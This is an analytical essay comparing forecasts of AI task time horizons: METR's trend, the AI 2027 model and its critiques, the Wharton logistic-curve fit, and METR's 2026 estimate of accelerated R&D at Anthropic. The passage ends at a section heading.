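An agent can only repair mistakes it notices, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback. Repair could therefore help less in a month of research, where feedback is slow, than in a month of programming. Zhao suggests planting errors in tasks of different lengths. Counting how often agents find and fix them would give a direct estimate of f and show whether it falls as tasks get longer.

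## AI 2027: a forecast in which each doubling comes faster

Critics of METR's trend line expect its growth rate to fall, but other forecasters expect it to rise. The best known of these belong to the AI Futures Project, which published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. AI 2027 describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. The turning point comes in March 2027, when a company builds a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

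According to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with forecaster Eli Lifland, these dates matched his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. They still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

### From 15 minutes to ten years

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumes that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. This doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and the roughly 3.5 months METR found for 2024 onward.

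They then had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but raised this to ten years on METR's scale. He did so because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were not the best in their field. His 80% range for the ten-year estimate ran from one month to 1,200 years.

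Lifland and Jurkovic also guessed the shape of the curve. Lifland put 45% on a constant doubling time, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on slowing growth, while Jurkovic put 50%, 40% and 10% on the same three cases. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and in the slowing case it took 10% more. A program repeatedly drew values for the uncertain quantities and recorded when each run produced a superhuman coder. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 and the 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039.

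If each doubling is 10% shorter, the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65 and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

4.5 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite at the start of 2029. The formula for such a curve gives no real number after the horizon becomes infinite. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number.

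The table gives the dates on which each curve reaches three targets, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

| 80% horizon needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | September 2027 | December 2028 | March 2031 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2028 | May 2031 | March 2039 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | September 2028 | December 2033 | September 2055 |

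If each doubling is faster than the last, the time horizon grows from a month and a half to 1,200 years in one year, so the choice of target hardly changes the forecast date. The same increase takes more than 24 years if each doubling is slower than the last.

### Reasons to expect faster doublings

In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic give one of their reasons for expecting each doubling to come faster. A system better than people at everything should be able to finish a task of any length that people can finish, so its horizon would be infinite. If developers build such a system by some finite date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

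They were unsure about this, because METR scores AI by how often it succeeds, whether or not people would do better. By that standard, a system exactly as good as the people METR timed would have a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

Lifland later became more confident, partly because of a thought experiment about a programmer who works 100 times as fast as normal and can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If a single attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of the 100 succeeds 87% of the time. The programmer could handle tasks of any length, as long as the chance per attempt never drops much below 2% and someone can tell which attempt worked. Identifying the successful attempt is easy for a program with good tests but hard for a research plan.

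An infinite horizon is therefore plausible for a system far better than people, but that doesn't help much in forecasting the next few doublings. The horizon could grow exponentially for years before the doublings speed up. Lifland's intuition was that the speedup becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, which are longer than METR's measured horizons. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that a superhuman system needs only a finite horizon, longer than one person's working life of about 80,000 hours. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to that length in about three and a half years.

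Another argument is that longer tasks need few new skills. Someone who can do one-day projects already knows how to plan, split up the work and notice mistakes, and a ten-day project mostly needs the same skills. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks was a smaller jump in difficulty than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the jump from one month to two takes 63% as long as the jump from one day to two.

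Doublings may already be coming faster on some tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that 50% horizons are growing superexponentially on easily checked software work, where AI systems can use tests to find and fix their mistakes. METR's measurements do not yet confirm this, as they show no clear change in the doubling time since 2024.

titotal doubts the claim even for people. An amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long programming job, but a year-long one calls for years of experience. There are also far fewer examples of long projects for AI to learn from. The argument about skills seems reasonable for long tasks made up of many checkable pieces, and much weaker for a year of research in which nobody knows until the end whether the first month's choice of direction was right. In neither case is there a measurement behind the figure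 of 10%.

The third reason is that AI could speed up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic included this speedup in every curve, even the one they called exponential. They attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. On Lifland's median estimates, AI assistance made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed.

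This reason is the most convincing because it gives a cause for faster growth, and there is now evidence from Anthropic that this is happening. But the original calculation left out diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace would stay doubled no matter how many of the easy improvements researchers had already made. When Lifland corrected this in May 2025, the median of the time-horizon forecast became 13 months later, a larger shift than from any other change in that revision.

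AI assistance raises the growth rate only if each doubling of the horizon adds more research effort than the next doubling requires. A rise from 1.1 to 8.5 over the 16 doublings between 15 minutes and ten years is 13% per doubling. That would roughly offset the 14% more effort that each doubling required in computer chips. It would fall far short of the 100% suggested by the growth of computing power in AI training, so companies would still have to add a great deal of computing power and staff.

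Lifland and Jurkovic also cited METR's faster doubling time for 2024 and 2025, but a single jump to a new constant rate would explain that change just as well. They also pointed to shrinking release delays. OpenAI reportedly held GPT-4 for seven months after its initial training, while xAI released Grok 3 after one month. But shorter delays bunch public releases together and make progress look faster than it is. Lifland agreed to remove the argument about delays after titotal pointed out that it supported the opposite conclusion.

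### What titotal found, and what the forecasters conceded

The critique's main complaint is that the early dates come much more from the assumed curve than from the data. METR's chart had 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two curves to them. Both curves grow faster than an exponential, have three adjustable parameters, and fit the data almost equally closely. In the AI Futures Project's type of curve, where each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite by 2030. The other curve gives a horizon of a few months at that date.

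One Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds 36 doublings, yet the most common result was a superhuman coder in 2026, and the median was 2035. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite, which depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink.

The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. This is sensible, but it means the forecast depends on a claim about exactly where AI was on the curve in 2025, and the data were much too sparse to show that.

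When run backwards, the simulation implied that AI assistance had made progress 66% faster since 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The median superexponential path also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

To show how widely forecasts could vary and still fit the data, titotal drew six curves, with arguments someone might make for each. The dates are when the curves reach the two forecasters' targets.

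| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant growth at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

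The first two curves have already proved wrong, at least for public models. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of METR's 27 hours, it is now about 5.4 hours. At the recent pace, it would reach a month and a half of work around July 2028, between the third and fourth curves.

Lifland preferred a second method that depended less on the shape of the curve. It started from the date when AI would match the best people on METR's RE-Bench problems and added time for what the benchmark leaves out. For example, Lifland allowed three months for handling large codebases and six for working without ready-made feedback. These additions totaled about two years, on top of the time-horizon step.

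titotal objected that nobody could check guesses about a technology that did not yet exist. The write-up also showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. The forecasters had entered their own dates, which they said the curve had informed. They later dropped the RE-Bench step.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most serious was a programming error that greatly exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. At the halfway point, the program made algorithmic progress 3.06 times as fast, instead of the 1.87 times Lifland intended. Fixing this alone made the median nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, and a few of the team's own, moved the time-horizon forecast from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end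 of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The forecasters continued to defend superexponential growth, and Lifland came to think it should have been given a probability above 45%. They also defended publishing such a rough model, because people making decisions about AI would otherwise rely on intuition alone. That is a reasonable argument for making a forecast, but it doesn't make this curve more likely to be right. The correction moved their dates by more than two years although the evidence about AI had hardly changed, which suggests that the original dates deserved little trust.

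### One number that moves the date by decades

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old calculation in December. Its first milestone is an automated coder, a system that can take over all of an AI company's coding. That milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power developers would need to train an equally capable system with the methods of a fixed reference year. Better algorithms therefore count as additional computing power.

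The model's doubling difficulty growth factor, d, sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. It works like the factor q in the formula for doublings that change in length, but applies to effective compute instead of months. If the first doubling takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the next takes d·τ. A d of 1 gives constant growth if effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. The low-hanging-fruit objection could mean that d is above 1 or that effective compute will grow more slowly.

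Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), points out that changing this one parameter can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and built an alternative model with eight parameters instead of 33.

A simplified calculation gives almost the same range, assuming an 80% horizon of half an hour at the end of 2025, a first doubling that took 5.5 months and steady growth in effective compute. The longer target is three years of work, the horizon Kokotajlo then thought an automated coder would need.

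| Doubling difficulty growth factor | Month-long tasks | Three-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 0.92 (Lifland's median) | 2028 | 2029 |
| 1 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 1.1 | 2031 | 2038 |
| 1.2 | 2034 | 2050 |

The three-year target is 13.6 doublings away, so a small change in d compounds many times. The month-long target is only 8.4 doublings away, and its forecast dates are seven years apart instead of 22. Disagreement about whether doublings get harder therefore matters much less for month-long tasks than for the fully automated coding that the AI Futures Project tries to predict.

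In the full model, setting d to 1 delayed Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. But starting from the more recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. Kokotajlo preferred superexponential growth on theoretical grounds. He did not take the recent speed-up as evidence for it, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought reinforcement learning was a more likely cause, and expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate as that boost faded.

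The forecasters kept their superexponential curve in the new model but accepted much of the low-hanging-fruit objection. With median inputs, the new model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the old model's. Only about one year of the difference came from new estimates of quantities such as the doubling time. About two came from modeling a smaller effect of AI on research, partly because the new model properly included diminishing returns. The rest came from slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need.

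### The 2026 revisions and the measured path

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR changed its task suite and measured new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

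By August, the group relied less on time horizons and more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and that people strongly disagree about the shape of the time-horizon curve. The simplest version of their uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date around May 2028.

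Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the shape of its curve matters less because the target is closer. Kokotajlo's estimate of 21 months would rise to 25 if each doubling took 10% longer than the last, and fall to 18 if each took 10% less time. A third method, based on company revenue, gave a similar date. The AI Futures Project found the agreement encouraging but acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

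In November, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic led to a larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the revision was broadly right but put the chance of arrival in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

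The same update put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but progress on most other measures had been slower. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

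Under the original assumptions, an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025 would grow to 5.1 hours by 20 November 2026 if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, or to 11 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. METR's latest results give a rough estimate of 5.4 hours, close to the constant case. This estimate is uncertain, because METR changed its tasks and the ratio between the two horizons varies from model to model, but it gives no sign of doublings getting steadily shorter.

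The version of the original forecast that combined shrinking doubling times with faster research was much further off. With Jurkovic's median inputs, it predicted a time horizon of more than 250 hours by mid-2026, over 40 times the estimate for November. Naam finds that the scenario's predicted horizons are also far above those on real research tasks inside OpenAI, and that the gap widened between June and October.

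## The Wharton paper: fitting a curve that levels off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that growth might already be slowing, whereas the AI 2027 forecasters assumed that doublings would get faster. The paper, by three University of Pennsylvania researchers, two of them at its Wharton business school, fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

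If the fit was right, the growth rate of time horizons had already fallen to half its early level by mid-2025, and the horizons would soon almost stop growing. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

### One curve for base models and one for reasoning

Ge and colleagues offer an explanation for the slowdown. Until about 2023, developers improved language models by training bigger ones on more data, which eventually became too expensive. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering. According to the paper, this started a second burst of progress just as the first was ending.

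Their second model gives each burst its own logistic curve:

h(t) = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t))

B is the quality of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon depends on B alone. The two parts multiply because reasoning adds more to a strong base model than to a weak one.

In Ge and colleagues' fit of this formula, B's inflection point is 21 November 2024 and R's is 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Further growth would need a third technology, which the formula does not include.

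The paper also proves a theorem about what happens when many such curves are multiplied together. It takes k logistic curves with the same steepness and a ceiling of 1, and spaces their inflection points evenly, at least 2 units of time apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Well before its inflection point, each curve grows roughly like e^x. Well after it, the curve stays close to 1 and contributes almost nothing. The product therefore grows like e^(kx) at first, then like e^((k−1)x) once the first curve has flattened, and so on. In this middle stretch it roughly follows

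exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, the product lies between a quarter and 1, so it can grow at most fourfold more.

This is the low-hanging-fruit objection in mathematical form. Overall growth slows as one technology after another runs out. With five curves, the growth rate falls from 5 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0.

The paper describes this as exponential growth that continues until the last inflection point, with a shrinking base. But a curve whose growth rate keeps shrinking bends downwards on a logarithmic chart. When the number of growing curves drops from four to two, each doubling takes twice as long. METR's line doesn't bend downwards, and it got steeper around 2024, so the theorem doesn't describe the trend it was meant to explain.

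The theorem goes wrong because it assumes all k technologies improve at full speed from the start, which would mean developers were already making rapid progress on reasoning in 2019. The fitted formula is more realistic, since reasoning adds nothing until it arrives. Technologies that arrive one after another can produce a nearly straight line. Suppose a new technology appears every 21 months and eventually multiplies the horizon by eight. The horizon then doubles every seven months on average, even though each technology levels off. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a technology of that size would have to appear every 11 months. Growth stops when the last technology levels off, and nobody could tell beforehand from the chart which one was the last.

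### What the error table measures

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the fitted and measured horizons. The errors are in squared minutes.

| Curve | What the fit tries to match | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 |
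| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | success on individual tasks | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve appears to fit best by a clear margin, but it is the only one fitted to minimise the error that the table reports. It also has three adjustable numbers, while METR's exponential has two.

Two of the results show that the ranking means little. The formula with two exponentials includes the single exponential as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so it could never fit worse if both had the same target. Yet its error is eight times the single exponential's. Likewise, the formula with two logistic curves includes the single logistic curve, but its error is seven times as large. These gaps come from the choice of target, so they can't show which shape is right.

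Squaring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. METR's line is about a third too low for GPT-5, which adds more than 2,000 squared minutes to the total error. A rough refit of the logistic curve to METR's published horizons gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of about 15 seconds, though METR measured more than five minutes. That 20-fold error adds fewer than 30 squared minutes. For GPT-2, the same curve gives less than a thousandth of a second, while METR measured two seconds.

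The logistic curve fits the models of 2025 very well and the models of 2019 to 2023 very badly. METR's logarithms are a better choice than minutes here because the dispute is about the growth rate, which depends on ratios. Minutes would be reasonable for someone who cared only about the latest models. The difference in units probably also explains why METR's own logistic fit put the inflection point so much later.

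The newest measurements are also the least certain in absolute terms. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The typical error (the square root of the error in the table) is 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. The difference between the two curves is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty about a single model.

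All five errors were measured on the same data used to fit the curves. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI used a stricter test, comparing curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, apparently because of reasoning models. This supports the idea that reasoning models started a new burst of progress, but gives no sign that the burst was ending.

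Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They call their comparison of errors unfair, consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show that existing forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. *Position*, the version for the machine learning conference ICML, has a bolder subtitle, which says that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract keeps the disclaimer and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

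### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

The fit would be fragile even with a fairer measure of error. The table shows two logistic curves, with ceilings of 100 hours and 10,000 hours. Both start with a doubling time of seven months and pass through 162 minutes in November 2025.

| Date | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 10.4 minutes | 10.1 minutes |
| September 2024 | 41 minutes | 41 minutes |
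| April 2025 | 82 minutes | 81 minutes |
| November 2025 | 162 minutes | 162 minutes |
| January 2027 | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| March 2028 | 31 hours | 43 hours |
| May 2029 | 64 hours | 170 hours |
| July 2030 | 88 hours | 650 hours |

Up to November 2025, the two curves never differ by more than 3%, while the top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more than four times the bottom. Fitting curves to data this uncertain can't show which one is right, even though AI reaches month-long tasks in 2029 on one curve and never reaches them on the other.

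Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens with every S-shaped curve. They write the speed of growth as

dy/dt = k · H(y) · y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping term that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its ceiling. For a logistic curve with ceiling L, H is 1 − y/L. Early data reveal k but very little about L, and after the inflection point the reverse is true.

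Real damping may not follow the logistic formula either. In one of the paper's examples, H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half its ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero. The curve is a perfect exponential up to the halfway point, so the ceiling can't be estimated from measurements taken before then, however many there are or however exact. If AI's time horizon followed a curve like this with a ceiling of 160 hours, growth would not slow until the horizon reached 80 hours, three times the longest METR has measured. The horizon would then level off just short of a month.

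A fitting program will still return a ceiling and a date. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving along with the current date until the epidemic reached its actual inflection point. Because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be about twice the current level. They advise treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is evidence that damping sets in unusually early.

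The Wharton fit follows this pattern fairly closely, with an inflection point less than six months before its newest model. Fitting a logistic curve to the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 could easily give a ceiling near 54 hours. That would rule out month-long tasks, but a fit at any earlier date would probably have given the same kind of answer.

METR's data contain an earlier example. On the original task suite, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, a later version had 8.5 minutes in November, and GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes in May 2024. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, so it can often fit three points exactly. The one that fits these points has an inflection point in February 2023 and a ceiling of 9.4 minutes, but o1 reached 39 minutes seven months after GPT-4o.

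### The implied ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge and colleagues wrote that as more data came in, researchers should check which curves had forecast progress more accurately. Checking their curve requires its ceiling, which is twice its value on the inflection date in early June 2025. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The curve therefore passed through roughly 105 minutes on the inflection date, and its ceiling is about three and a half hours.

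A model had already passed that ceiling when the paper came out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but Ge and colleagues' data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This measurement alone could not have refuted the curve, because its uncertainty range started at 1 hour 50 minutes, but it would have changed the fit substantially. With Opus 4.5 included, logistic curves with any ceiling above about ten hours fit METR's figures almost equally well, and so does an exponential with no ceiling.

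The models of 2026 exceed the implied ceiling much more clearly. Lee gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the low end of its range, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. A chart in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on slowdowns called too early shows the first model released after the analysis well off the Wharton curve. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours for the best public model, nearly eight times the ceiling.

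METR's change of tasks in the meantime can't account for the gap. The largest increase METR reported for any model when it introduced the new suite was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about 5.4 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's 12.

The paper's conclusion also allows for growth that is "possibly linear". From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose by about two hours in a little under a year. Another year at that pace would have brought it to around five hours in November 2026, so a linear forecast was also much too low.

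The ceiling in the second model, which has separate curves for base and reasoning, is probably wrong too, though the evidence is weaker. At the reasoning curve's inflection point in June 2026, R was at half its ceiling and B was past half of its own, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold after that. The forecast stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until July, so it had reached four to five hours by then, which puts the final ceiling below 20 hours. A 27-hour horizon is above that ceiling, but the largest correction METR has considered for errors in task lengths would reduce it to 11 hours.

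The Wharton paper's forecast was also too low for the period before its curve levels off. For February 2026, both the forecast and METR's long-run trend line implied a time horizon of around three hours, a quarter of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. Neither accounted for the faster growth that had begun around 2024.

### Whether growth needs another curve

The 2026 results refute a ceiling of three and a half hours and an inflection point in June 2025, but not the idea that growth depends on new techniques. Ge and colleagues assumed in their model that progress levels off without another breakthrough, and left experts in the field to judge how likely one is. Reasoning may have a much higher ceiling than they estimated, or something else may have contributed to the growth.

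Tools built around the models, such as programs that run code and check results, are a plausible candidate for the second explanation. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from these tools, and less from making the models larger. Marcus sees this as a reason to doubt that the trend will continue. But if the tools did contribute that much, a third curve was already rising, and Ge and colleagues' model included only two. A plateau forecast based on the techniques in use will always leave out the ones that have barely started.

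How much this matters depends on the target horizon. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon grew 18-fold in 18 months, and Ge and colleagues attribute most of that growth to reasoning. Going from the current 27 hours to a month of work takes a sixfold increase. One more technique with a smaller effect than reasoning would be enough, even if every existing technique stopped improving today. A year of work is 74 times the current horizon, so reaching it would probably take at least two new techniques.

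## Anthropic in 2026: a faster trend and its causes

Reinforcement learning gave developers a new way to lengthen time horizons in 2024, but that source of growth could run out too. In early 2026, soon after METR's new task suite made the trend look steeper, one forecaster predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. The forecaster argued that horizons were growing about tenfold a year because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base, and that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing power.

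### The slowdown forecast for 2026

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends 5% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold each year while total training compute grows 3.5-fold, reinforcement learning will take up half the total after a little over two years. From then on, it can't grow much faster than the total.

There was good evidence that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, which were METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On all three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in METR's trend to October 2024.

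Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of programming problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, so the result is roughly consistent with that training having caused the faster progress elsewhere. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

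The predicted return to a seven-month doubling time has not happened so far, although METR's 3.6-month estimate is an average over a longer period and could miss a slowdown in the last few months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on METR's January suite. Going from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year means doubling about every five months, but the two horizons were measured on different tasks. The forecast also allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so it could still come true.

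The same forecaster saw one way growth might speed up instead, with AI helping to develop its successors. Models would probably need a horizon of about six months of work to double the pace of research inside AI companies, and at the current rate they would reach that in early 2028. METR reported about a doubling at Anthropic in November 2026, when the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours.

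### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work inside the company. METR staff interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

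The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A steady rise in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A slope 1.9 times as steep therefore means that the growth rate r is 1.9 times as high.

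Anthropic's best models up to February 2026 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, according to company figures quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. If the five-point rule (the horizon doubles with every five points) also holds for AECI, the horizon doubles every 4.4 months at that pace and every 2.3 months at 1.9 times that pace. METR has not measured a doubling time that short, so the rule may not hold for the newest models.

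The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices. The public evidence points to a faster trend, but not clearly to a doubling.

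### A single jump or a steeper line

In the spring, the case for a lasting change was weaker. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old AECI line, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. But Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only one point above the line. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

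METR's assessment added three unreleased Anthropic models. Their training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the newer models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

These models can help distinguish between the two explanations. After a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate and stay a fixed distance above the old line, but if the trend has become steeper, they should move further and further above it. METR thought the new models made a lasting change more likely.

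Toby Ord still reads the scores differently, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that allowing for this gain lowers Ord's estimate of the speed-up to 1.4. The correction is reasonable when so few models determine the slope. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other parts of the analysis, all of which Anthropic had redacted.

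Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi. After the report, he said his estimate had been seriously wrong. So at least some well-informed observers had not initially assumed a large acceleration.

### How much of the speed-up was catching up

METR's estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was catching up. Another is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its competitors had, so the scores understated how good its earlier models were.

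A company can catch up without anyone finding a faster way to do research. Suppose the best models in the industry improve at a constant rate and a company starts six months behind. If it draws level within a year, it makes 18 months of progress in 12, a speed-up of 1.5. Catching up in a year would explain a speed-up of 1.9 only if Anthropic had started about 11 months behind. If the industry had itself sped up by a factor of 1.4, a gap of six months would be enough.

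Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. METR also warns that the baseline may be unusually low, since Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was rather slow. Either would make 1.9 a poor predictor of future progress, because a company that has caught up can no longer gain by copying what its competitors already do.

The lower figure is more relevant to forecasts of month-long tasks. The time-horizon trend follows the best model from any company, so a company that is only catching up doesn't affect it. But once Anthropic is ahead, its pace determines how fast the trend rises. At 1.4 times the old rate, the industry would still be speeding up.

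### AI assistance or bigger budgets

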